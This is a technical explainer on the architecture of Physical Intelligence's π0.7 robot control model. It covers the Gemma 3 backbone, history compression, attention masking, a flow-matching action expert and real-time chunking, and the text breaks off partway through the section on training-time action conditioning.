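# The architecture of π0.7, Physical Intelligence's robot model

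## What π0.7 is and the ideas needed to follow it

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robot arms. Physical Intelligence, a US start-up, published it on 16 April 2026. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out commands for the arms. Peeling vegetables, one of the jobs the company tested it on, is a good place to see what that involves.

A two-armed robot might have to peel a carrot, with a peeler and a cutting board in front of it. The model receives the latest images from the robot's cameras, up to six earlier frames from each camera at one-second intervals, and the robot's current joint positions. It also receives a short text. In an example from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the model, the text names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"), followed by four labels: a speed of 8000, a quality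 of 5 out of 5, no mistakes, and "joint" for the type of command wanted. The speed label gives the length of the whole task in control steps, so 8000 means 160 seconds at 50 steps a second. The prompt can also include up to three images of how the scene should look once the step has succeeded.

The model outputs a list of 50 consecutive commands for the arms and grippers, which covers one second of motion. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new list, which the model computes from newer images. A 160-second peeling job therefore uses roughly 320 to 530 lists. The job also includes steps before and after the peeling, and Physical Intelligence scores it out of nine points: one for picking up the peeler, four for how much of the skin comes off, one for putting the vegetable in a bowl and three for scraping the peelings into the trash.

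π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and text into robot actions. It joins two networks. The larger one, the backbone, processes the images and text, and the smaller one, the action expert, generates the motion. Ai and colleagues write that they aimed less to propose a new architecture than a method for training VLAs on more varied data, and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training recipe more than the architecture. The architecture is slightly awkward to study because many of its parts come from the company's earlier models, and a good result for the whole model could owe more to the data than to any of those parts.

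### Release and availability

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). The company develops models that can run on other makers' robots. It announced the new model in *π0.7* (2026), which came with a paper and an email address for anyone who wanted to apply such models to real work, but no download.

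Physical Intelligence released the code and weights of π0, its first general model, in February 2025. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a network, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run it. The weights of the next model, π0.5, followed in September 2025, according to the update log in *openpi*, the company's public repository for both models. The repository also includes a variant of π0 named π0-FAST. It does not include π0.7, and the company does not appear to have released that model's weights anywhere else as of early December 2026.

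Physical Intelligence opened a hosted service in beta on 13 October 2026, and outsiders can apply to use it. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, use them to adapt a model on computers that the company manages, and then run the adapted model over the network. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers "our latest models" without naming them. π0.7 was still the newest model named on the company's website at the end of October, so the service may well run π0.7 or something built on it, but that is a guess. The company had not published prices when the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) covered the launch later in October in *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* (roughly, "Is the OpenAI of robotics here?").

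The company Tensor Auto has published its own code for a model of this design in *Source code for opentau.policies.pi07.low_level.modeling_pi07_low_level* (2026). This code defines the network's structure but doesn't include the numbers that Physical Intelligence's training produced. So for now, only Physical Intelligence can remove a part of the real π0.7 and measure what changes.

### Transformers, tokens and parameters

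Both halves of π0.7 are transformers, the type of neural network that underlies ChatGPT. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a chatbot, each token holds a word or part of a word, but in π0.7 a token can also hold a patch of a camera image, a reading of the robot's joints or one step of a motion. Inside the network, every token is a long list of numbers, which each layer recomputes in turn. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

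Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer scores all the others, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. This lets the word "peeler" in the prompt pick up information from the image patches that show the peeler. Designers can block attention between chosen groups of tokens, and much of π0.7's architecture consists of rules about which tokens can attend to which.

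The parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training consists of repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting the parameters slightly so that its output comes closer to the right one. A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Google's robot model RT-1 had 35 million (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*), and π0.7 has about 5 billion.

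Developers usually train a large network in more than one round. Pretraining is the long first round on broad material, such as text and images from the web. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a narrower set of examples, which takes far less data than starting from nothing. A company that wants a robot to fold boxes can fine-tune a general robot model on box folding alone, and until recently this produced the best results. With π0.7, Physical Intelligence used the same parameters for every task in its main tests, without fine-tuning them for any individual task.

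### From a vision-language model to robot commands

The backbone of π0.7 began as Gemma 3 4B, an open vision-language model from Google that takes images as well as text. A model of this type can answer a question about a photograph, but it has no output for moving a robot arm.

Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to be called a VLA, and its way of closing that gap is still the easiest to follow. Lee describes how Google trained a vision-language model to reply with numbers instead of words. The prompt contained a camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift. The reply was a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in which three of the numbers gave a position for the gripper, three gave an angle, and the last gave how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and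 the cycle repeated. Moving one can might take dozens of cycles.

RT-2's numbers are end-effector commands. The end effector is the part at the end of the arm, here the gripper, and the command gives its target position and orientation. Software then calculates the joint angles that will put it there. Joint commands skip that calculation and give a target for each joint directly. π0.7 can produce either type, depending on the label at the end of the prompt. Ai and colleagues compared the two on their earlier models, in tests where a robot had to do a task recorded on a different robot, and saw no substantial difference. They used joint commands for the same kind of test with π0.7.

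π0.7 also departs from RT-2 in generating many commands at once. The 50-step list from the peeling example is an action chunk, and there is a plain practical reason for it. At 50 commands a second a new one falls due every 20 milliseconds, while the fastest configuration of π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds for a single run. A model of this size that produced one command per run would fall behind at once. The chunk comes from the action expert, which turns random noise into a smooth motion by a method named flow matching.

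The examples for training come mostly from people. In teleoperation a person steers the robot's arms by remote control through a whole task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. For RT-2, human workers did this more than 130,000 times with 13 robots over 17 months, by Lee's account. Training then adjusts the model to reproduce the operator's commands from the images that went with them. In slightly simplified notation, the objective that Ai and colleagues give for π0.7 is

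$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(A,O,C)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(A \mid O, C)\big]$$

Here $A$ is a chunk of recorded actions, $O$ is the images and joint readings up to the moment the chunk starts, $C$ is the prompt, $D$ is the collection of recordings and $\theta$ is the parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the observations and the prompt. Flow matching optimises this objective only approximately. The symbol $\pi$ is the field's usual one for a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions.

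Under this formula, a model can meet the objective equally well by imitating clumsy peeling or skilled peeling. Robot developers have often discarded clumsy recordings for this reason. Physical Intelligence kept them, along with failed attempts and recordings of its own earlier models at work. The speed, quality and mistake labels in the peeling prompt, $C$, show the model how the recordings differ.

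### The parameter count and the two networks outside it

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in the backbone and 860 million, a little under a fifth of the total, in the action expert. The backbone's 4 billion include a 400-million-parameter vision encoder, which converts images into tokens.

Two other networks can run beside the VLA, and neither is included in its 5 billion parameters. A high-level policy with the same architecture as π0.7 writes the subtask instructions, such as "pick up the peeler" in the example, though a person can give them live instead. A world model, which is a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws the pictures of the desired scene. Both are optional because training randomly left out parts of the prompt, which prepared π0.7 to work without them. When all three networks run, more than 20 billion parameters contribute to what the arms do, most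 of them outside the VLA. Some of the company's results come from this full setup and others from π0.7 without the image generator, which matters for any claim about what a 5-billion-parameter model can do.

### The robots

In robotics, an embodiment is a particular robot body with its arms, grippers, cameras and control rate. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 mainly on four embodiments.

| Robot | Cameras | Commands per second | Length of a 50-step chunk |
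|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms on a mobile base | front, both wrists, rear | 50 | 1 second |
| Two lightweight arms, static | front, both wrists | 50 | 1 second |
| One lightweight arm, static | front, wrist | 50 | 1 second |
| Two UR5e industrial arms, static | front, both wrists | 20 | 2.5 seconds |

All of them have simple grippers with two parallel jaws. The model's output goes to a PD controller rather than directly to the motors. This controller is a standard feedback rule that pushes each joint towards its target based on how far away it is and how fast that gap is changing. A calculation converts end-effector commands to joint positions before they reach the controller.

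A large share of the training data comes from arms that resemble the lightweight ones. Unlike the other robots, the UR5e pair has much longer and heavier arms that stand at the sides of the table, while the lightweight pair works from one edge, so a motion copied from the small robot often won't suit the large one. Physical Intelligence also describes the UR5e system as hard to teleoperate, because the heavy arms have a lot of inertia and the grippers are relatively imprecise. It is among the robots with the least data in the training set. The company collected no recordings of it folding laundry, then used it to test whether π0.7 could fold a shirt.

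## The Gemma 3 backbone and what it receives

Physical Intelligence built the backbone from Gemma 3 4B, one of four open models that Google DeepMind released in March 2025. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 4B version on 4 trillion tokens by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the word probabilities of a larger one. Google released the weights under its own terms of use rather than a standard open-source licence.

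### Inside Gemma 3 4B

Gemma 3 4B has about 4.3 billion parameters, with 417 million in the vision encoder, 3.2 billion in the transformer layers, and 675 million in a table that has one row for each of the roughly 262,000 text tokens the model recognises. The table is large because Gemma covers many languages, so a robot that receives short English prompts probably uses very little of it. The action expert brings the total to about 5.2 billion, which Ai and colleagues round to 5 billion.

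The vision encoder is a version of SigLIP, an image transformer that Google trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a token and runs the tokens through its own layers. Gemma normally uses images of 896×896 pixels, which give 4,096 tokens. It then averages each 4×4 block of tokens into one, leaving 256 for the language model.

π0.7 uses images of 448×448 pixels, a quarter of the area. The Gemma Team tested this resolution on a small 2-billion-parameter model with a short training run. Going down from 896 to 448 pixels lowered the score from 59.8 to 45.4 on questions about scanned documents, from 58.0 to 53.5 on text in photographs and from 33.7 to 31.6 on infographics. All three tests involve reading text, so they give little idea of what the lower resolution costs a robot that has to find the edge of a shirt.

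Each transformer layer in Gemma is either global or local. A token can attend to everything before it in the sequence in a global layer, but only to the nearest 1,024 tokens in a local one. Gemma has five local layers for every global one, which saves a lot of memory on long documents. The Gemma Team found that even a ratio of seven to one barely affected how well a model predicted text.

### Which of these details hold for π0.7

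Ai and colleagues confirm that π0.7 started from Gemma 3 4B, that its vision encoder also came from Gemma, and that its images are 448×448 pixels. Their description of the architecture omits the number of layers, the number of tokens per image and the local attention. Tensor Auto had to decide all three to write its own version, and its decisions are in *Source code for opentau.policies.pi07.gemma3_with_expert*.

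The 34 layers in that code come from Google's released model, so π0.7 also has 34 unless Physical Intelligence removed some. 256 tokens per image is a fairly safe guess, because Gemma produced that many at every resolution Google tested.

Five of Gemma's 34 layers use global attention and 29 use local attention, which is normally limited to a window of 1,024 tokens. Tensor Auto's code ignores that limit in all 29 local layers, and a comment in the code gives the reason. The model card for π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, describes attention among all the image tokens, and four cameras with 256 tokens each already fill the window. If three subgoal images, which show the desired scene, followed the camera images, a text token in a local layer could attend to those three and only one of the four camera views. Removing the limit adds little computation because a robot's whole input is fewer than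 2,000 tokens. The choice is sensible, but it relies on a document about the older model.

Tensor Auto also starts from the pretrained Gemma rather than the chat version, and its code freezes the vision encoder by default, but neither choice is evidence about the real π0.7.

### From camera frames to tokens

The mobile robots provide the most input, with four cameras and up to six history frames per camera. In MEM, the memory system that supplied this part of the design, six frames means the current one and five earlier ones. The maximum is 24 camera frames if Ai and colleagues count the same way, or 28 if the six history frames exclude the current one.

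The three subgoal images cover the front and wrist views but not the rear. With the 24 camera frames, they bring the maximum to 27 images. At 256 tokens each, 27 images would take 6,912 tokens, but the backbone receives only 1,792 because each camera's history uses no more tokens than a single frame.

| Input in the fullest case | Amount | Tokens that reach the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 4 views × 6 frames = 24 | 4 × 256 = 1,024 |
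| Subgoal images | 3 | 3 × 256 = 768 |
| Text | one prompt | a few dozen |
| Robot state | 6 readings | 6 |

The token counts for images depend on Tensor Auto's figure of 256. Ai and colleagues state that the encoder compresses a history to the same number of tokens as one frame, so the saving doesn't depend on that figure.

### How the encoder compresses history

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (*MEM*, 2026) developed the encoder at Physical Intelligence and first added it to π0.6. MEM, short for Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, also includes a running text summary of what the robot has done so far, which a high-level policy updates.

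The simplest way to give a robot a visual memory is to encode every past frame separately and pass all the tokens to the backbone. Torne and colleagues timed this on π0.6 with four cameras and one NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. With more than a few frames, each run of the model took longer than earlier work had found acceptable for dexterous tasks. They instead compress the frames inside the vision encoder, before passing tokens to the backbone.

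In an ordinary SigLIP layer, each patch attends to the other patches of the same image. Most layers of the MEM encoder keep this attention over space unchanged. Every fourth layer adds attention over time, in which each patch attends to the patch at the same position in earlier frames before the usual attention over space. In the upper layers, the encoder discards the tokens of all past frames, so from then on it can use only the past information already in the current frame's tokens.

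In simplified notation, let $v_{p,t}$ be the information that patch $p$ offers at time $t$, with $t=0$ for the current frame and negative numbers for earlier ones. The two steps are

$$\tilde v_{p,t} = \sum_{t' \le t} a^{(p)}_{t,t'}\, v_{p,t'} \qquad\qquad y_{p,t} = \sum_{p'} b^{(t)}_{p,p'}\, \tilde v_{p',t}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are attention proportions that add up to one. The left-hand sum mixes one patch position across the current and earlier frames. The right-hand sum then mixes the results across the positions within a frame. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes the same order for another robot model with a video encoder of this design.

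Separating attention over space from attention over time saves a lot of computation. With $n$ patches per frame and $K$ frames, full attention over both needs $n^2K^2$ scores, while the separated version needs $Kn^2 + nK^2$. SigLIP's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 448-pixel image has 32×32 = 1,024 patches. For six frames, full attention would need about 37.7 million scores per layer, and the separated version would need about 6.3 million, of which attention over time accounts for less than 1%.

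The wrist cameras move with the arm, so after a second the same patch position can show a completely different part of the scene. This could make comparisons over time less reliable, but the layers between those comparisons probably reduce much of the problem by spreading information across the whole frame.

The encoder has no new parameters. Attention over time reuses SigLIP's weights for attention over space, and the encoder marks the age of each frame by adding a fixed signal $e(t)$ to its tokens. Torne and colleagues set $e(0)=0$. With a single frame, the left-hand sum has one term with a proportion of one, so $\tilde v = v$ and the encoder behaves exactly like the original. Gemma's pretrained weights therefore work with it unchanged, and subgoal images, which have no history, can go through the same encoder as the camera frames.

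History still adds time, because the lower layers of the encoder process all six frames. With both history and subgoal images, a run of π0.7 can take 127 milliseconds instead of 38. Ai and colleagues don't report how much of the increase comes from each.

Torne and colleagues also tried a cruder form of compression on the same backbone, averaging the past frames into one memory token, but it did worse on their memory tasks. Their own encoder also did much worse when they added it only during fine-tuning. Once they had pretrained a model with six frames, however, they could fine-tune it to extend its memory to 18 frames over 54 seconds.

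### Training with inputs missing

During training, Ai and colleagues removed the entire history from an example with probability 0.3, and removed the rear view, if there was one, with the same probability. If the two removals were independent, about half the examples from mobile robots kept both.

Images are left out during training probably for the same reason as parts of the prompt. A model trained only with full sets of images might do badly when some were missing. The 38-millisecond configuration runs without the history encoder, and most of the test robots have no rear camera.

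Removing the history may also prevent causal confusion, in which a model that receives its own recent past can learn to continue what it was doing instead of reacting to the scene. The model can't copy past behavior from an example that has no history. This is only a plausible side benefit, though. Torne and colleagues found that their model with memory matched the original π0.6 on dexterous tasks that need no memory, and they credit this mostly to varied training data.

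### Text and robot state

Gemma handles the text prompt as any chatbot would. Its tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, and the table described above gives the numbers for each one.

The robot's joint positions are harder to feed in, because Gemma has no input for them. π0.6 wrote them out as text, which works for a single reading but takes many tokens for a history of readings. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers has 14 positions. Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so even two-digit values would take 28 tokens per reading and 168 for six readings.

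π0.7 follows MEM and uses a linear projection instead. For a reading $q_t$, the token is

$$s_t = W q_t$$

where $W$ is a grid of learned numbers with one column for each position in the reading and one row for each number in a backbone token. A token in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, so 14 joint positions become 2,560 numbers by multiplication and addition alone. Each reading takes one token, and six readings take six. When training removes the history frames, it masks out the matching state tokens as well.

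The projection also keeps the exact values, whereas π0.6 rounded each position to one of a fixed set of steps. The drawback is that $W$ has to be learned from robot data, because Gemma's pretraining included plenty of written numbers but no projected joint readings. With 14 positions, $W$ has only about 36,000 parameters.

### Which tokens can attend to which

Once all the inputs are tokens, a mask determines which tokens can attend to which others. The table shows the pattern Ai and colleagues describe in their main text. Each row is a group of tokens, and the columns show what that group can attend to.

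| | Camera images | Subgoal images | Text | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera images** | yes | no | no | no |
| **Subgoal images** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Text** | yes | yes | earlier text only | no |
| **Actions** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The action expert processes the action tokens, and the backbone processes the other three groups. Training adds another group, called FAST tokens, which encode the motion as a discrete code. The mask prevents the FAST tokens and the action tokens from attending to each other. The table omits the robot state because the description of the mask does not assign it to a group. Ai and colleagues define joint readings as part of the observation, so the state tokens probably belong with the camera images.

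Because of this mask, the instruction cannot change how the backbone processes the camera images. Asking for the peeler instead of the carrot does not change the image tokens for either object. The text tokens attend to the image tokens, and the action tokens can then attend to both.

The paper is inconsistent about where the subgoal images go. The main text puts them before the prompt text, as in the table, but the caption to the appendix's mask diagram puts them after it. With the images after the text, the subgoal tokens could attend to the instruction, but the text could no longer attend to the subgoals. The camera and text tokens would then come out the same with or without subgoal images, which might suit a model that has to work in both cases. The action tokens can attend to everything in either order, so the difference may not matter much in practice, though anyone rebuilding the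 model would have to choose one.

### What a pretrained backbone contributes

Robot recordings cover far fewer objects and phrases than the web does. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue in *π0* that a robot model can inherit general knowledge and reasoning by starting from a vision-language model. One instruction in the π0.7 tests, to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup", relies on a connection between spoons and soup that is common in web text but rare in robot recordings.

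To measure the benefit of starting from a vision-language model, Black and colleagues trained a second model, π0-small, without one. π0 did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because π0-small had only 470 million parameters to π0's 3.3 billion and its designers had changed several smaller details to suit training without a pretrained start.

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), a later and better-controlled comparison, reports that performance fell by more than 20% on every benchmark when policies were trained from scratch instead of from a pretrained vision-language model. This is good evidence that pretraining helps, but the reason is still unclear. The gain could come from knowledge about things like soup and spoons, or just from a vision encoder that can already pick out objects.

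General web pretraining doesn't seem to be the best possible start, either. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes VLAct, a backbone pretrained further for robot control. Each comparison changed only the backbone's weights and kept the action-generating part, the robot data and the fine-tuning budget the same. The gains ranged from 7.6 to 21.4 points. π0.7's backbone also trains further on robot data after Gemma's pretraining, so it may already have some of this benefit.

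A newer or larger backbone is not reliably better. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on real robots, but does not test Gemma 3. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but PaliGemma 2, the oldest of the three, was the only one with any success at folding a shirt, and the developers chose it for the rest of their work. Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence chose the first PaliGemma for π0 partly because it was convenient and small enough for real-time control, and they write that any vision-language model would fit their framework.

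Two compressed versions of π0.5 give some idea of how much of a backbone a robot needs. Multiverse Computing, a company that shrinks AI models, published them in December 2026 under the name Ash. They are about 60% smaller than the original and scored higher in simulated tasks (EconoTimes, *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board*, 2026). On MolmoSpaces, one of the simulated benchmarks, one version reached 30.8%, compared with 20.5% for the original.

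Most of that lead apparently comes from extra training. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), a machine-written commentary and therefore a weaker source, gives separate figures for the effects of extra training and compression. A full-size π0.5 with further training on simulated data scored 29.9% on MolmoSpaces, nearly as much as Ash. On LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark, the original model scored 53.7%, and the compressed version scored 53.9% after a repair stage. Compression seems to have had almost no effect on performance in these tests.

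Barlark puts the original at 3.62 billion parameters, so Multiverse Computing removed more than 2 billion. The action expert in π0 had only 300 million, and if π0.5's is about the same size, most of the removed parameters must have come from the backbone. Much of a web-trained backbone therefore appears unnecessary for simulated tasks of this kind. The tests are weaker evidence about unusual instructions in a real kitchen, where broad knowledge ought to matter most. They also aren't evidence against pretraining, because Ash started from pretrained weights.

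There is no such test for π0.7, since the ablations that Ai and colleagues ran vary its data and prompt but not its backbone. Its predecessor, π0.6, also started from Gemma 3 4B, so a better choice of pretrained model can't explain why π0.7 follows an instruction like the one about soup more reliably than π0.6.

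## The action expert and how it generates motion

The action expert, the smaller of π0.7's two transformers, turns the backbone's activations into motion. It always works on 50 tokens, one for each command in an action chunk.

The action expert is a full stack of transformer layers with a simple layer at each end, a single grid of learned numbers. The first simple layer turns each command (14 numbers for a typical two-armed robot) into a token, and the last turns the finished token back into a command. In the transformer layers between them, the 50 action tokens attend to one another and to the backbone's activations. It would take less computation to replace the expert with one small output layer that converts the vision-language model's last activations directly into joint targets.

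This arrangement comes from π0, which Black and colleagues describe as one transformer with two sets of weights. Image and text tokens go through the backbone's weights, action tokens go through the expert's, and the two groups interact only in each layer's attention operation. The word "expert" comes from mixture-of-experts models, which also send different tokens through different weights.

The action expert is part of the same model as the backbone, not a separate controller. Every run of π0.7 includes both networks. The backbone must run first, because the expert works from what it computes. Some other robot models pair a large network that plans at a low rate with a small, fast one that generates the actions, as Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) note in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. In π0.7, the PD controller is separate and receives only the finished commands.

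Because the two networks exchange information only through attention, the expert can use fewer numbers per token than the backbone. In π0, the expert used 1,024 and the backbone 2,048. If each expert layer attends to the backbone layer at the same depth, the two networks must have the same number of layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which examines the internals of several VLAs, gives 18 layers for the expert in π0.5, the same as in π0. Ai and colleagues don't give the expert's depth in π0.7. OpenTau, Tensor Auto's code library, includes a version of π0.6 whose expert has about 860 million parameters and 34 layers, as many as its backbone. The expert in π0.7 is the same size and also works with Gemma 3 4B, so it probably has 34 layers too, with about 25 million parameters in each.

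The expert is small because it runs several times for each chunk, while the backbone runs only once. In every attention layer, each token provides a key, which other tokens use to score it, and a value, which holds the information they mix in. The images and prompt stay the same while the model generates a chunk, so π0 stores the backbone's keys and values and reuses them. On a consumer graphics card with three camera images, π0's vision encoder took 14 milliseconds, the rest of the backbone took 32, and ten passes through the expert took 27 in total. π0.7 can reuse the backbone's keys and values in the same way because its mask prevents image and text tokens from attending to the actions.

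### Why the average motion can be wrong

Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a spoon. The operator steered left around the cup in half the recordings and right in the other half. Call the left path −1 and the right path 1, with the cup at 0.

Suppose half the example paths pass a cup on one side, at 1, and half pass it on the other, at −1, with the cup at 0. A network that gives a single answer and learns by minimising squared error does best by answering 0, for an average squared error of 1. If it answered 1, it would be exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2. Training therefore favours the path that hits the cup.

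RT-2 avoided this by assigning a probability to every possible number, so it could give left and right a probability of one half each. But it generated numbers one at a time, and a chunk for a two-armed robot contains 50 × 14 = 700 of them. The FAST tokens used to help train π0.7's backbone shorten this list, but the *π0.5* paper (2025) still describes generating them one at a time as requiring too much computation for real-time control.

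The action expert has to generate all 700 numbers together, producing a path to the left of the cup on some runs and to the right on others. Each path has to stay on one side for the whole chunk, because a path that switched sides halfway would also hit the cup. The action expert can do this because the 50 action tokens attend to one another.

### Flow matching

Flow matching, the method π0.7 uses for this, starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible motion. To create a training example, the software takes a recorded chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

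$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The number $\tau$ is the flow time. It measures progress from noise to action and has nothing to do with the robot's clock. At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded motion. The rate of change along this path is

$$\frac{dA^{\tau}}{d\tau} = A - \epsilon$$

This is the velocity that the network learns to predict. Its inputs are the noisy chunk, the flow time, the observations $O$ and the prompt $C$, and training minimises the squared error

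$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\theta}(A^{\tau}, \tau, O, C) - (A-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

When the robot is working there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The software draws fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves the noise a short way in that direction and repeats. π0.7 does this five times, so each step covers 0.2 of the flow time:

$$A^{\tau+0.2} = A^{\tau} + 0.2\, v_{\theta}(A^{\tau}, \tau, O, C)$$

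For example, if the noise for one of the 700 numbers starts at −1.0 and the right command is 0.4, the velocity is 0.4 − (−1.0) = 1.4, and each step adds 0.28. The number goes from −1.0 to −0.72, −0.44, −0.16, 0.12 and 0.4. These are scaled values rather than joint angles. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence scaled each command dimension to between −1 and 1, and π0.7 probably uses similar scaling.

The sign of the velocity often causes confusion. The π0 and π0.5 papers give the target as $\epsilon - A$, but the integration rule in the π0 paper adds the velocity while moving from noise to action. Used together as printed, the target and the rule would take the number in the example from −1.0 to −2.4. *πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) uses $A-\epsilon$ with noise at time 0, as this report does.

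### Why the velocity changes along the way

The velocity in that example stays at 1.4 only because there was one right answer. With the cup in the way there are two, and the same noisy value could have come from either. Squared error again pushes the network towards an average, but now it is the average velocity at a given noisy value and flow time. Since $A-\epsilon = (A-A^{\tau})/(1-\tau)$, the ideal velocity at the value $x$ is

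$$v^{*}(x,\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A \mid A^{\tau}=x] - x}{1-\tau}$$

For two equally likely paths at −1 and 1, and noise from a standard normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives the expected action as $\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)$. Starting from noise of 0.5, five steps go like this:

| Flow time | Value | Expected action | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.34 |
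| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | | |

The value first drifts towards the cup, because pure noise carries no information about which side to take. Later, the value is more likely to have come from the right-hand path, so the velocity turns to the right. A start at −0.5 would end at −1 in the same way. The random starting noise therefore determines the side, and averaging the paths does no harm because the network recomputes the average as one side becomes more likely.

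With only five steps, a start very close to the middle might not move far enough to miss the cup. A start of 0.01, for example, ends at about 0.32. About 1 noise draw in 125 falls that close to zero. Smaller steps would narrow the range of starts with this problem. π0 and π0.5 used ten steps. A real chunk has 700 linked numbers and a learned velocity that is only approximately right, so we can't tell from this toy case how often π0.7 has the problem.

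### How the flow time enters the network

In the table, the value is close to 0.34 at flow time 0.6, and the right velocity is 1.29. At flow time 0, the right velocity for the same value would be −0.34. The network therefore needs the flow time as an input to predict the velocity correctly.

π0 combined the flow time with the noisy actions once, at the entrance to the expert. π0.7 uses adaptive RMSNorm, which brings it in at each layer. RMSNorm is short for root-mean-square normalisation, a standard step that keeps the numbers in a transformer at a manageable size. It divides each token's numbers by their root mean square and multiplies the results by learned scales. In the adaptive version, a small network computes the scales $g_i$ from the flow time:

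$$y_i = g_i(\tau)\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

A change in $\tau$ therefore turns some of a token's $n$ numbers up and others down, so the same layer can behave differently at the start of the process than at the end. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which examines and modifies the activations of VLAs, describes two such adjustments in every layer of π0.5's expert, one before attention and one before the block that processes each token on its own.

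Training also needs a rule for choosing $\tau$. For π0, Black and colleagues chose small values more often, so that the network trained more on very noisy chunks. They argued that the average action is hard to predict because the camera images narrow down the right motion far more than a caption narrows down a picture. At $\tau=0$, the noisy chunk contains no information about the action, so the network can use only the images, joint readings and prompt. Ai and colleagues don't give the rule for π0.7.

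### How long a run takes

π0.7 executes 15 or 25 commands from each chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the robots and 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on the slower UR5e pair.

The fastest run took 38 milliseconds to compute the next chunk, which is just under two control steps at 50 commands a second. Ai and colleagues measured this on one H100 GPU with three cameras and five flow steps. The slowest run took 127 milliseconds, or a little over six control steps. Generating the subgoal images takes much longer, but separate GPUs do this while the VLA keeps running.

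The simplest way to handle the delay is to execute part of a chunk, then stop and wait for the next one. Black, Galliker and Levine point out that these pauses slow the robot down and make its motion differ from the training recordings, in which robots didn't stop every half second.

Starting the computation early removes the pauses but can make the arm jerk when it switches chunks. In an example from the same paper, the current chunk takes the arm above an obstacle. Computing the next chunk takes seven control steps, and that chunk takes the arm below the obstacle. Either path would have worked, but switching between them partway requires a violent jerk. Averaging the two chunks softens the jerk but sends the arm towards the obstacle, the same problem as in the cup example. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also traces jerky motion to switches between two valid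 continuations.

### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution is real-time chunking (RTC). While the model prepares a new chunk, the robot will certainly execute the next few commands of the old one. RTC holds these commands fixed at the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit them. Image generators do something similar when they fill in a missing part of a photograph.

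The original version needs no special training of the model. At each flow step, the software estimates the finished chunk and compares it with what remains of the old one. It then uses backpropagation, which is normally used to find parameter updates in training, to push the noisy actions towards agreement with the old chunk. The push is at full strength for commands that the robot will certainly execute, weakens over the later commands that both chunks cover, and is zero after the old chunk ends.

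Real-time chunking (RTC) was tested on π0.5 with six two-armed tasks, in 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay didn't change RTC's throughput, but it steadily slowed the stop-and-wait method. Averaging the chunks made the arms oscillate enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. RTC also finished tasks sooner even after the waiting time was subtracted, so part of the gain must have come from better movement. It had a large lead in the final score in lighting a candle with a match, the only task that didn't allow a second attempt.

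The extra backpropagation raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, adding to the delay the method is meant to handle. π0.7 uses a later version from *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which moves this work into training.

For each training example, the software picks a delay of $d$ control steps. It leaves the first $d$ commands of the recorded chunk clean and adds noise only to the others. The flow time then differs between tokens:

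$$\tau_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } j < d \\ \tau & \text{for } j \ge d \end{cases}$$

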